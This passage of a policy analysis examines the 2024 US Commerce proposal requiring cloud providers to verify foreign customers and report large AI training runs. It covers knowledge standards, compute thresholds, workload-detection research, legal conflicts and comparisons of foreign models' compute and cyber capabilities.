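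The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from the customer identification program requirement after consulting defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence officials. The Secretary would consider, among other things, how well the provider detected red flags and supervised its resellers, whether it helped criminal investigations, and whether it joined other companies in a consortium to share data on abuse without exposing customers' private information. The Secretary could also exempt a particular foreign reseller, and could withdraw any exemption at any time.

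The exemption would not cover the AI reports required by § 7.308. Commerce expressly excluded that section, and the two powers it cited for granting exemptions both concerned identity checks. The exclusion also makes practical sense, because a provider can be very good at catching hackers without telling the government anything about its lawful customers' training runs.

An exempt provider would still have had to report AI training runs, but without two requirements that supported that duty. It would not have had to submit the certification form, on which other providers would describe their tools and procedures for detecting reportable runs (§ 7.304). It also would not have had to collect customers' identities in advance, although it would have needed most of the same details once it had a run to report. Commerce did not explain how an exempt provider should fill either gap.

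### What Commerce thought it would cost

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower number is a core group of IaaS providers, assuming they sell everything directly. The higher number adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in the Census Bureau's figures, although Commerce thought most of them did not resell IaaS.

Commerce estimated that the proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. About $144 million of the high figure was for running and updating customer identification programs. For the low figure, Commerce assumed that 20 firms would each have 100 new accounts a year subject to the rule. That is 2,000 new accounts a year for the entire industry, which looks far too few for a market that Commerce said four large companies dominate.

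Commerce allowed 20 minutes for each identity check and valued a manager's time at $118 an hour, including benefits and overheads, or about $39 per customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared this with a 2022 survey by the firm Fenergo, in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review and took at least 31 days. The Coalition represents companies that would have paid for the checks, and a bank review may involve much more than establishing who the customer is. Even so, 20 minutes seems optimistic for a foreign company with several layers of owners.

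Commerce estimated the same average time, 20 minutes, for an AI report. A provider would have to estimate the number of operations, describe the training and the protection of the weights, list four years of security incidents and certify that everything was true, correct and complete. Twenty minutes might be enough to fill in the form, but it is hardly enough to gather the information. Elsewhere, Commerce estimated that each affected provider would spend 28 to 80 hours of staff time a year on AI reports and reseller paperwork combined, and it put the total cost at $25,525 to $15.2 million. It did not give separate figures for the two or predict how many AI reports it would receive.

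Commerce's estimate of the government's costs contains an error. Commerce expected two officials to spend ten hours each on every one of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour, and gave the total as $409,200. Those figures multiply to $1,023,000.

Commerce lacked the data to put a value on the proposal's benefits. It described them in terms of the harm foreign attackers can do, such as stealing intellectual property, altering files and shutting down services. It did not list any benefit from learning about foreign AI training.

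## What a cloud provider can know about a customer's training run

The January 2024 proposal would have required a provider to report a foreign customer's training run only if the provider had "knowledge" of the run. The government would therefore have learned only what providers could see or find out about their customers' work.

### What counts as knowledge

The knowledge standard comes from 15 CFR 772.1, part of the export-control regulations, and BIS used it again in its 2025 export-control guidance. Commerce explained in the proposal that a provider has knowledge of a transaction if it is certain or nearly certain that the transaction exists or will happen, or if it is aware of a high probability of this. Officials can infer that awareness if the provider consciously disregards facts it has or willfully avoids learning others.

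Suppose the developer in São Paulo rents 20,000 AI processors directly from the company in Oregon. If the developer sends a specification for a model that meets the technical conditions, the Oregon company has actual knowledge. If the developer's engineers only mention that they are training a very large language model, the company is probably aware of a high probability that the model meets the conditions, because it can see the size of the order. If a manager suspects this and tells the sales staff not to ask questions, officials could infer knowledge. The case is harder if the developer gives no reason for renting the processors, because the order suggests a big AI project but not necessarily a training run above the threshold.

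Exporters usually know more of the relevant facts at the start than cloud providers do. A company that ships a machine tool knows what the machine can do, but has to find out who will use it and for what. A cloud provider rents the same processors to many customers, and whether it must report depends on what each customer does with them.

Commerce also described the standard more loosely in the proposal's passage on penalties, writing that a provider would commit a violation by not reporting a transaction it "knows or should know" about. Lawyers generally use "should know" for something a reasonably careful company would have discovered. A provider that had neither seen nor looked for warning signs might be safe under the definition but liable under the looser wording.

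### Whether providers would have had to monitor

Section 7.308 would not have required providers to monitor their customers' machines, but providers would have had to describe their procedures and tools for detecting reportable runs on the certification form (§ 7.304 in AGORA's copy of the text).

A provider with no such tools could presumably have said so. It could not lawfully have claimed to have them, because a false statement to Commerce would itself have been a violation. However, § 7.305 would have let Commerce choose which providers to assess based partly on how likely foreign customers were to train reportable models on the providers' machines. After an assessment, Commerce could have recommended measures to address that risk, and a provider that ignored them would have looked riskier the next time.

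The proposal therefore contained no express duty to monitor, but it gave providers good reasons to do so. Lawyers read it similarly. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) listed "monitoring" among the obligations it would impose, and Wilson Sonsini told clients in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* that providers would be responsible for determining whether customers might be training a reportable model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that the proposal presumed providers could monitor and interpret their customers' software.

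### Who holds the facts

A provider would have needed some facts to decide whether to report and others to fill in the report. It holds only some of them:

| Fact | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and internet addresses | The provider |
| Type and number of processors, and hours of use | The provider |
| Start and end dates | The provider knows the rental period; the customer knows the training schedule |
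| Number of operations | The customer; the provider can estimate a maximum |
| Training practices | The customer |
| Protection of the model's weights | Mostly the customer; the provider knows what security it supplies |
| Security incidents in the past four years | The customer |
| The model's purpose and likely abilities | The customer, as far as anyone knows before training |

A provider has records from billing and from running the machines, but the details of a training run are inside software that the customer installed and controls. BSA (2024), whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, told Commerce that many providers deliberately limit their own access to customers' data to protect it. Many have also signed contracts that forbid them to look except in narrow circumstances, and some countries' laws restrict them further. BSA added that providers generally cannot see whether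 a customer has ever lost control of its model weights or source code, which the report would have had to cover.

The last row of the table is the most awkward for the rule because Commerce defined a reportable model partly by what it could do. The definition included models that could help find software flaws, trick people into giving up passwords, or spread disinformation. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, pointed out that almost any model that generates text or images could help spread disinformation. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition concluded that providers would have to report every foreign customer who worked on any AI model. Commerce planned to prevent this by publishing technical conditions later. These could have been as simple as a number of operations, which a provider can at least estimate.

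### Estimating the operations

Egan and Heim had proposed converting a customer's billed chip hours into operations. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

maximum operations = processors × seconds of use × peak operations per second

If the developer rents the 20,000 processors in Oregon for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the provider can calculate the maximum size of the training run. Each processor can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. The maximum is therefore 20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the 2023 order's interim threshold of 10²⁶.

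No training run reaches the peak, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If the developer achieves 40% of the peak, a plausible rate for a large run, the total is about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. The run would cross the threshold only above 64% of the peak. The developer could calculate the total directly by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, neither of which the provider knows. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters and 26 trillion training tokens needs about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

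A cautious provider that relied on the maximum would therefore report this customer, while one that assumed 40% would not. Commerce did not say which figure to use. The H100 can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a provider that did not know which number format the developer used would also have to double its maximum.

Even a perfect count of operations would not show what they were for. The developer might train one model for 90 days, or ten smaller ones in succession, none of them near the threshold. It might also use the processors only for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions. BSA argued for a threshold based only on computing power, but conceded that such a threshold might catch too many customers because providers lack the technical ability to distinguish the purposes of large-scale computing.

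### Telling training from other work

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which Heim wrote with a larger group, examined whether such distinctions were technically feasible. It treated classifying a customer's workload as separate from verifying the customer's identity and measuring the computing power used.

Classification relies on different kinds of computing using a processor in different patterns over time. During training, the processor repeatedly runs the model on a batch of data, calculates the errors, and updates the parameters. Inference doesn't include that update. These patterns appear in the processor's moment-to-moment power draw and in the readings it provides about its own activity.

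*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested this on a single H200, a newer Nvidia processor. The researchers used a probe to measure the processor's power draw ten million times a second, and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 openly available language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They then checked whether a classifier could sort the traces into training, inference and non-AI work, including traces from models it had not been trained on.

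It was right 97% of the time. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.955 across the three categories, where 1 is perfect. The parameter update seemed to make training easy to recognise. Most of the useful signal was at fairly low frequencies, below about 20,000 cycles a second, so cheaper equipment might be enough.

The method is meant for an outside inspector who does not trust whoever runs the machines, as under an international treaty. A cloud provider has an easier job because it owns the machines and can measure their power use without asking anyone. But the experiment measured only one processor, and a large training run uses thousands.

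A classifier with a 97% success rate would also produce many false alarms if a provider applied it to every customer. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large accounts, ten of which belong to customers training a model. If the classifier wrongly flags 3% of the others, the provider gets about 30 false alarms along with the ten real cases. It could reduce false alarms by measuring each account repeatedly, or by checking only accounts whose maximum operations come near the threshold. Egan and Heim expected few customers to come that close.

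Besides power use, a provider can draw evidence from the processors themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses processor readings that a provider can collect without slowing down the customer's work. Its dataset includes 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 that do not involve machine learning. The researchers disguised the training as something else in 59 of the training workloads, which makes the dataset a harder test than one made up of cooperative customers. The paper contrasts this approach with WAVE, another 2026 system, which identified inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy but added 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time. At that rate, a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours, a delay no provider could impose on a paying customer.

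Readings from a processor are useful only if the provider can trust them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current AI processors provide little trustworthy information about their own use, and that a capable adversary could interfere with the readings they do provide. It proposes timing small test calculations, which take longer when the processor is busy with other work. This can reveal that a processor is in heavy use, but a provider would need to know more than that under § 7.308.

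The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that classifiers can currently separate the two, but only while their patterns remain distinct. Developers increasingly improve a model's answers by using more computing power during inference, and they adapt finished models with further training. As the two kinds of work grow more alike, they may become harder to classify, and knowing which one a customer is doing may reveal less about what the customer's model can do.

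Little of this was available to providers in January 2024. Researchers had used power readings to identify programs on scientific supercomputers by 2020, but the experiments on modern AI processors described here date from 2026. If Commerce had asked providers in January 2024 for their detection tools, most could probably have described only a calculation based on billing records. With today's classifiers, they could also determine fairly well whether a customer is training a model at all, but not what the model can do or whether the customer is acting for a foreign person.

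### What the seller of a large cluster already knows

In April 2024 the Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and so cannot know when a customer is training a model. It argued that even if providers could see the software, they would not have staff who could judge whether it met the technical conditions. Eleven associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote in the *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that the AI reporting duty was "not practically implementable" because providers do not have ready access to customers' training and security practices. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was one of the eleven, so the two filings are not independent evidence.

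Customers negotiate for 20,000 processors, often for months, rather than renting them on a website with a credit card. The provider has to reserve the machines, connect them and supply the power. By the time the two sides sign, the provider knows who is buying and how much. It probably also has a good idea why, since the network that suits a single large training run differs from the one that suits thousands of small jobs. Commerce's first example of a covered transaction involved a signed training agreement, so it seems to have had such a deal in mind.

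This reply is persuasive for the largest runs on computing power sold directly to the customer, which Biden's threshold was meant to catch. It especially weakens the Coalition's objection, because most of the Coalition's members are small and medium-sized businesses, few of which could host a run of 10²⁶ operations. The objection is stronger coming from BSA, whose members include companies that could.

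A provider knows less about a training run when a foreign reseller negotiates the deal, because, as BSA told Commerce, providers cannot see into a reseller's systems. A customer may also sign a lease for several years and move the same processors between training and inference as its needs change. What it told the provider at the start may then soon be out of date, though the provider would still know whom to ask.

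Knowing the buyer was also the main benefit that supporters expected. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security, described the purpose of the rules as "shining a light on who, exactly, is training the most powerful AI systems". A provider that could supply only a name, the number of processors and the dates would still have helped with that. Those facts would have covered the minimum report in Biden's order, if somebody had first established that a reportable run was taking place. Most of the visibility problem came from the further details that Commerce added in § 7.308.

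### How a provider learns of an attack

Attackers also run their own software on rented machines, but providers do notice cyber attacks because an attack, unlike a training run, has to send traffic to outside targets. When a server scans thousands of addresses for weaknesses or floods a website, the traffic crosses the provider's network, where the provider can recognise the pattern without opening the customer's files. If the provider misses it, someone who receives the traffic may complain.

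The red flags in § 7.306 include suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, and notices from customers, victims of identity theft or the police. The eleven associations described similar methods in their letter, saying that their members already analysed the risk of customers' behaviour, had processes to detect and stop suspicious activity, and responded quickly to incidents.

None of these methods would help much with training. A developer training a large model gives nobody a reason to complain and keeps most of its traffic inside the cluster. Its heavy, steady use of expensive processors is what a provider wants from a good customer. Training does leave a recognisable pattern in the power supply, as the 2026 experiments showed, but the provider has to look for it, and an innocent run produces the same pattern as a dangerous one.

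This is one reason several commenters asked Commerce to handle the two duties separately. BSA described Trump's order as aimed at the misuse of cloud services and Biden's as managing their legitimate use. The eleven associations wanted the rule split in two so that Commerce could rework the AI part with industry, and suggested limiting that part to customers from countries of concern. CTA (2024), another trade body, wrote that AI raised complex challenges distinct from those of customer identification. All of them represented companies that would have gained from delay. Still, BSA thought know-your-customer rules could help the government see where developers were training the most capable models, if Commerce applied the rules only to those models.

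### Whether providers could pass on what they knew

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 might have barred a provider from telling Commerce what it knew about a customer's training run. The Act protects the records of people who use communications and computing services. Salgado and Litt (2024) argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the proposed reports appeared to violate it. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence.

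The Act covers any company that offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a communications system, which closely matches the definition of IaaS. It may not give the government a customer's records unless officials first obtain legal process, the customer consents, or a narrow exception applies, such as one for imminent danger to life. According to BSA, officials need a subpoena for basic details such as a name, address and means of payment, a court order for other records (which might include the length of a training run or the number of operations), and a warrant for anything that reveals the content of a communication. Under § 7.308, the provider would have sent Commerce most of this information within 15 days without any of these steps.

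Biden had relied on IEEPA, but Salgado and Litt argued that IEEPA, a general law from the 1970s, does not override the Act, which is later and more specific. They added that Congress could have written an exception for declared emergencies but did not. CDT agreed, and argued that renting computers to foreign customers was not an emergency in the Act's sense. The trade body SIIA (2024) and the Global Network Initiative, in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*, also saw a conflict with the Act. The argument looks strong, particularly because Commerce did not mention the Act in connection with the reports. Salgado and Litt allowed that Commerce might have an answer, but Commerce never issued a final rule that could have included one.

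The identity checks did not have this problem, because providers would have kept those records until an investigator came with legal process. CDT found no conflict with the Act there but objected on privacy grounds. It warned that the stored records would attract the kind of attackers the rule was meant to stop. It also worried that, because a driver's licence does not prove that someone is a US person, providers might ask Americans for passports and keep copies, including those of journalists and dissidents. It wanted providers to destroy such documents promptly after checking them.

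CDT asked Commerce to drop the AI reporting duty or limit it to providers outside the Act. Industry groups preferred to rely on the customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for a safe harbor (protection from penalties) for any provider that accepted a customer's own statement about whether its model was reportable. BSA went further and proposed that foreign customers report directly to the US government when they used more than a set amount of computing power. The provider would only check that the customer had reported.

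BSA's version would largely avoid the Stored Communications Act, because the provider would disclose nothing. It would also put the questions about training methods and past security incidents to the customer, the only party that can answer them. The Oregon company could withhold its processors until the developer in São Paulo had filed. Under both versions, however, a customer could give false answers. A safe harbor would at least need an exception for providers that had reason to doubt what they were told. Otherwise, it would reward the willful avoidance that the knowledge standard was meant to prevent.

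A provider could check a customer's statement against the electricity the processors used. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes this approach, using recordings from H200 processors that include periods of training hidden within work declared as inference. Checking a declaration is a more limited task than identifying an unknown workload, because the provider only has to decide whether the measurements fit the declaration.

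## Which training runs the threshold would catch, 2023 to 2026

Providers would have needed to know which training runs to report, even if they could measure every run perfectly. The identity checks applied to every foreign account, including free trials, but the AI duty in Biden's order applied only to projects that might cost a customer $140 million or more in rented processors.

The two limits suit different problems. An attacker can do serious damage from a ten-dollar server, so a rule for tracing attackers has to cover small accounts. The AI duty was aimed at unusually capable models, and Biden set its limit well above the computing power used to train the leading models of October 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks this computing power, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the limit was almost five times higher.

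### The interim test

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, sets two conditions, and a model must meet both. It must require more than 10²⁶ operations, and its training must run on a cluster of machines in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second "for training AI". The machines may connect "transitively", so one can reach another through others in between.

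Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ each. With 8-bit numbers, 50,000 would be enough. The 32-bit format designed for AI runs about half as fast as 16-bit, so it would take 200,000. Biden did not specify a format. The words "for training AI" suggest the formats that developers train in, but these now include both 16-bit and 8-bit. BIS's export controls on chips avoid this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation.

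The length of a run follows from the size of the cluster:

time = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the peak that the run achieves. At 40%, a cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second needs 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. In that time 100,000 processors use about 69 million processor-hours, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A developer who reached the same utilization in 8-bit arithmetic could reach 10²⁶ operations in the same time with half the processors and half the money, because the order counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

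A smaller cluster can do the same work more slowly:

| H100 processors | Combined peak, 16-bit | Time to pass 10²⁶ at 40% | Within the interim test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 29 days | Yes |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 58 days | Only if the peak is the 8-bit one |
| 20,000 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 145 days | No |

All three runs use the same number of processor-hours and could produce the same model. The interim test would therefore not have covered the developer in São Paulo, who rented 20,000 processors, no matter how long the training lasted, and the Oregon company's difficulty in estimating operations would not have mattered.

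That conclusion assumes that the "cluster" is only the part the customer rents. Suppose the Oregon company has 100,000 connected processors in the building and rents 80,000 of them to other customers. The test is based on the machines' theoretical maximum, which could mean everything on the same network, although it seems natural to count only the fifth that the developer's model uses. On the broader reading, a customer with the same contract might be reportable in a large data centre but not in a small one.

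Biden's order was stricter with American developers. Section 4.2(b) used the same two figures as separate triggers. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report it whatever the size of its cluster, and a company that owned a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report that even if nobody had trained a large model on it. An American company that took 145 days to train such a model would therefore have had to report it, while a foreign company that did the same on 20,000 rented processors would not have appeared in any cloud provider's report, at least on the narrower reading of "cluster".

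He did not explain the difference. The cluster condition is easier for cloud providers to apply, because they know exactly how many processors they have and how fast the network is, but can only estimate how many operations a customer runs. A hosting company without a cluster of that size could have ignored the AI duty.

### What the 2024 proposal left open

The interim test was to last only until Commerce wrote its own conditions, and Commerce's proposed definition includes no number of operations. In AGORA's copy of § 7.301, a model is reportable if it has "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern", and also has capabilities that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce copied its definition of a dual-use foundation model from Biden's order. The only figure in that definition is a minimum of "tens of billions of parameters",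 which many language models now exceed.

Commerce then added that a model "shall be considered" reportable if it meets the technical conditions in interpretive rules that Commerce would publish later. Agencies can normally issue such rules without asking for public comment first. That could have let Commerce update the conditions as the technology changed, but companies commenting in 2024 did not know which customers the rule would cover.

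It is also unclear whether the later conditions would have been the whole test, because Commerce wrote "if" rather than "only if". The interpretive rules might have settled every case, or only the obvious ones, with the capability clause covering the rest. Commerce's third example of a covered transaction supports the broader reading. In that example, "new insights about the model's capabilities" can make the deal reportable, which they could not do if the test were simply a number of operations.

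The choice between the broader and narrower readings would matter most for a model that was well below the threshold but unusually good at finding software flaws. A provider that knew about this ability would have to report the model only under the broader reading.

Commerce defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The definition sets no minimum amount of computing, so it includes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for a particular purpose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was trained on 33 trillion tokens. A customer who trained it on another billion tokens would add about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/33,000 of the original training.

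Whether fine-tuning crosses a threshold depends on whether the operations used in the original training count toward the total. If they do, a hospital's small job adapting a very large downloaded model to its medical notes could be reportable, though under the interim test the hospital would also need to use a huge cluster. If only the new operations count, almost no fine-tuning would be reportable, even if it was meant to make a general model better at breaking into computers. The capability clause might have caught that case if someone at the cloud company knew about it.

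Epoch AI faced the same question when it counted large models, and it decided not to count fine-tuned versions separately. It noted that discussions of the European Union's AI Act were moving toward the same approach, except where changes "significantly modify" the risk. Commerce's proposal has no such test.

Calculating the total computation used in a modern training project is hard even when a single company does all of it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, describes training a base model, then a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and finally a single model that learns from the specialists. Commerce did not specify whether the total for the final model should include the computation used to train the specialists.

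A developer might also use different providers for different stages of training because of price or availability. Each provider would then know only its own share, and the proposal did not expressly require it to ask about the rest. A provider that did know about the customer's other contracts might still have had to file, because its own deal "could result" in a reportable model. The interim test would have excluded some of these projects anyway, because it required a large enough cluster in a single data centre.

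### Measuring foreign models against the number

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, a few weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together, and then by six, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 3% of the threshold. V3 soon became one of the best-known AI models outside the United States, but the interim test would not have required a cloud provider to report its training to Commerce, even if DeepSeek had done it all on rented US computers.

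Foreign models have grown since, but those whose developers publish enough detail to estimate training computation are still well below 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3 and a tenth of the threshold. This estimate excludes the specialist training stages.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for the South Korean government's "sovereign AI" project. The developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 processors. Even if every processor had run at its full 8-bit speed throughout, about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would have been 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The cluster's peak speed was about 2% of what the interim test required.

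It is less clear whether Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, crossed the threshold. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calls it the largest release with downloadable weights as of July 2026, and gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. To pass 10²⁶ operations, K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro. Training it on V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. So K3 probably fell short as well, unless Moonshot used far more data than DeepSeek or used a lot of computing power in later stages of training.

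These models show how large foreign developers' projects are, but not whether the rule would have covered any of them. The rule would not have applied to a developer that used its own processors, or rented them from a foreign company with no American supplier, whatever the project's size.

Epoch AI's list of very large models, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵ operations. Only two have an estimate above 10²⁶, and both are American. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and Epoch thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so the model may fall below the threshold. Several other models on the list have no estimate.

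Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump had revoked the order a month earlier. No developer, foreign or American, is known to have released a model above the order's threshold during the fifteen months it was in force, although Grok-3 was presumably in training before the order ended.

Epoch AI projected that, if the trends continued, around 30 notable models would be above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection is hard to check because developers disclose so little. In its May 2026 table, Epoch AI gave no compute estimate for leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

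### What training compute predicts

The same table does have estimates for some slightly older models, next to their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number:

| Model | Developer's country | Release | Estimated operations | Share of threshold | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% | 126.0 |
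| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 500% | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 66% | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4% | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6% | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 have nearly the same score, with a difference well within the margin of error, but Grok 4 is estimated to have used about 86 times as much training compute. K2.5 also scored far above GPT-4 with little more than a quarter of the training operations. Within three years, developers had learned to train much more capable models with the same amount of compute. A threshold fixed in 2023 therefore corresponds to a more capable model each year, and a model with the abilities that worried Biden can now fall far below it.

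Training compute still predicts performance to some extent. When a developer publishes too little to calculate the operations, Epoch AI sometimes estimates them from test scores. When it checked this method on models whose true totals it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method would be a poor way to decide who has broken a rule, but it would not work at all if compute and performance were unrelated. Epoch got this accuracy only by leaving out less efficient models, because efficiency improves over time. It did not test the method on reasoning models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before answering. The relationship is therefore useful for comparing models built at about the same time by similar methods, but much less useful for a fixed legal threshold that has to last several years.

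General test scores also measure hacking ability only indirectly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published more direct evidence in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer.

The first part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, some solvable by a technically minded beginner and others meant for experts. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. A foreign developer was thus months behind a leading American model in hacking ability, using a base model trained with about a tenth of the operations in Biden's threshold.

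V4-Pro did worse on longer attacks. AISI gave the models a simulated company network of about 20 machines and measured how far they got through a 32-step break-in, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even when it came out seven months earlier. AISI treated this test as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks to use and they had no defenders.

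Overall, AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, but it used a different cyber index, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show whether the gap has started to widen again.

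A model several months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

Larger models may still have an advantage at the hardest tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in a joint British and American government test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. K3's lead among open-weight models is consistent with size helping, but one model is weak evidence, and the lead may come from better data or methods.

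Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run a model after it is trained. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, in DeepSeek's own tests, the smaller V4-Flash could match V4-Pro on reasoning when given more time to think, even though it took only about a quarter as many operations to train. It still trailed V4-Pro on the most complex autonomous tasks.

Running such models is cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated break-in, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who downloads V4-Pro and runs it on a rented American server is not training a model, so he would face the identity check but would not trigger an AI report.

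### The case for a simple threshold

Defenders of a training-compute threshold can accept most of this, because the compute figure is available before there is a model to test. Under a capability clause, the provider would have to predict the abilities of somebody else's unfinished model.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2024) told BIS that the government would face a problem too, because monitoring these models would require it to determine whether a model had the "potential capabilities" in question. CSET recommended going ahead with only the identity rules for now.

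A high threshold also exempts nearly all developers. On Epoch AI's list, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have included 33 models, and a threshold of 10²⁶ only two with a known compute estimate. Few companies would have to report, so officials could read every report carefully and ask about the model's abilities, which can't be determined from compute alone.

A further argument for a high threshold is that new dangers tend to appear first in the largest models. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began in two closed American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It could not tell whether open-weight models would repeat them. If the most expensive training runs do produce new dangers first, a high threshold could give the government early notice. But the developers have not published the compute for either model, and the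 argument supports the duty on American developers better than it supports a rule about foreign customers. The foreign models with public compute estimates mostly reached similar abilities later and with less compute, and a high threshold misses projects like these.

Commerce could have lowered the threshold. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million at the same assumed price of $2 an hour. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max would have exceeded that threshold, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵, and V4-Pro's base training would have fallen just short. To include Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, Commerce would have had to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10²⁴, at which a run costs less than $6 million. Each reduction would cover more companies with ordinary commercial projects, and better training methods would soon make another reduction necessary.

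Testing finished models avoids that problem, and the federal government adopted a voluntary framework for doing so in 2026. The framework reportedly did not cover open-weight models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Such tests can measure hacking ability directly, but only after training, and a cloud provider is in no position to run them on a customer's model.

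## Attackers and AI developers as targets of one rule

An attacker who rents a server tries to hide his identity, but a company that trains a very large AI model usually has no reason to and often releases the model under its own name.

An identity record is more useful for tracing attackers than for assessing AI developers. Investigators who trace an attack to a rented server need to know who rented it. When a foreign company trains a model on American processors, the provider usually has the company's name already. Officials would want to know what the model will be able to do, who will use it and whether the developer will publish its weights. Yet six of the ten items that Commerce wanted in an AI report concerned the customer's identity and account, and none of the other four covered the model's abilities or intended use.

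Some AI developers do hide. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* cites a report by The Information, another news site, that DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips in late 2025. A company that cannot lawfully buy such chips might also rent them through a front company, and the ownership checks in the 2024 proposal could have helped expose it. But that company would be evading export controls, which Biden did not mention when he created the reporting duty. A rule against such evasion would target customers who conceal a link to a restricted country. Reports on a French or Brazilian developer that gives its real name would do little to help enforce it.

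### What Commerce could have done with a report

After receiving a report, Commerce could have asked the provider for more information about anything that raised national security concerns. Under § 7.305, in AGORA's copy of the text, it could also have assessed a provider whenever it chose, repeated the assessment every year and requested an audit of the provider's identity checks.

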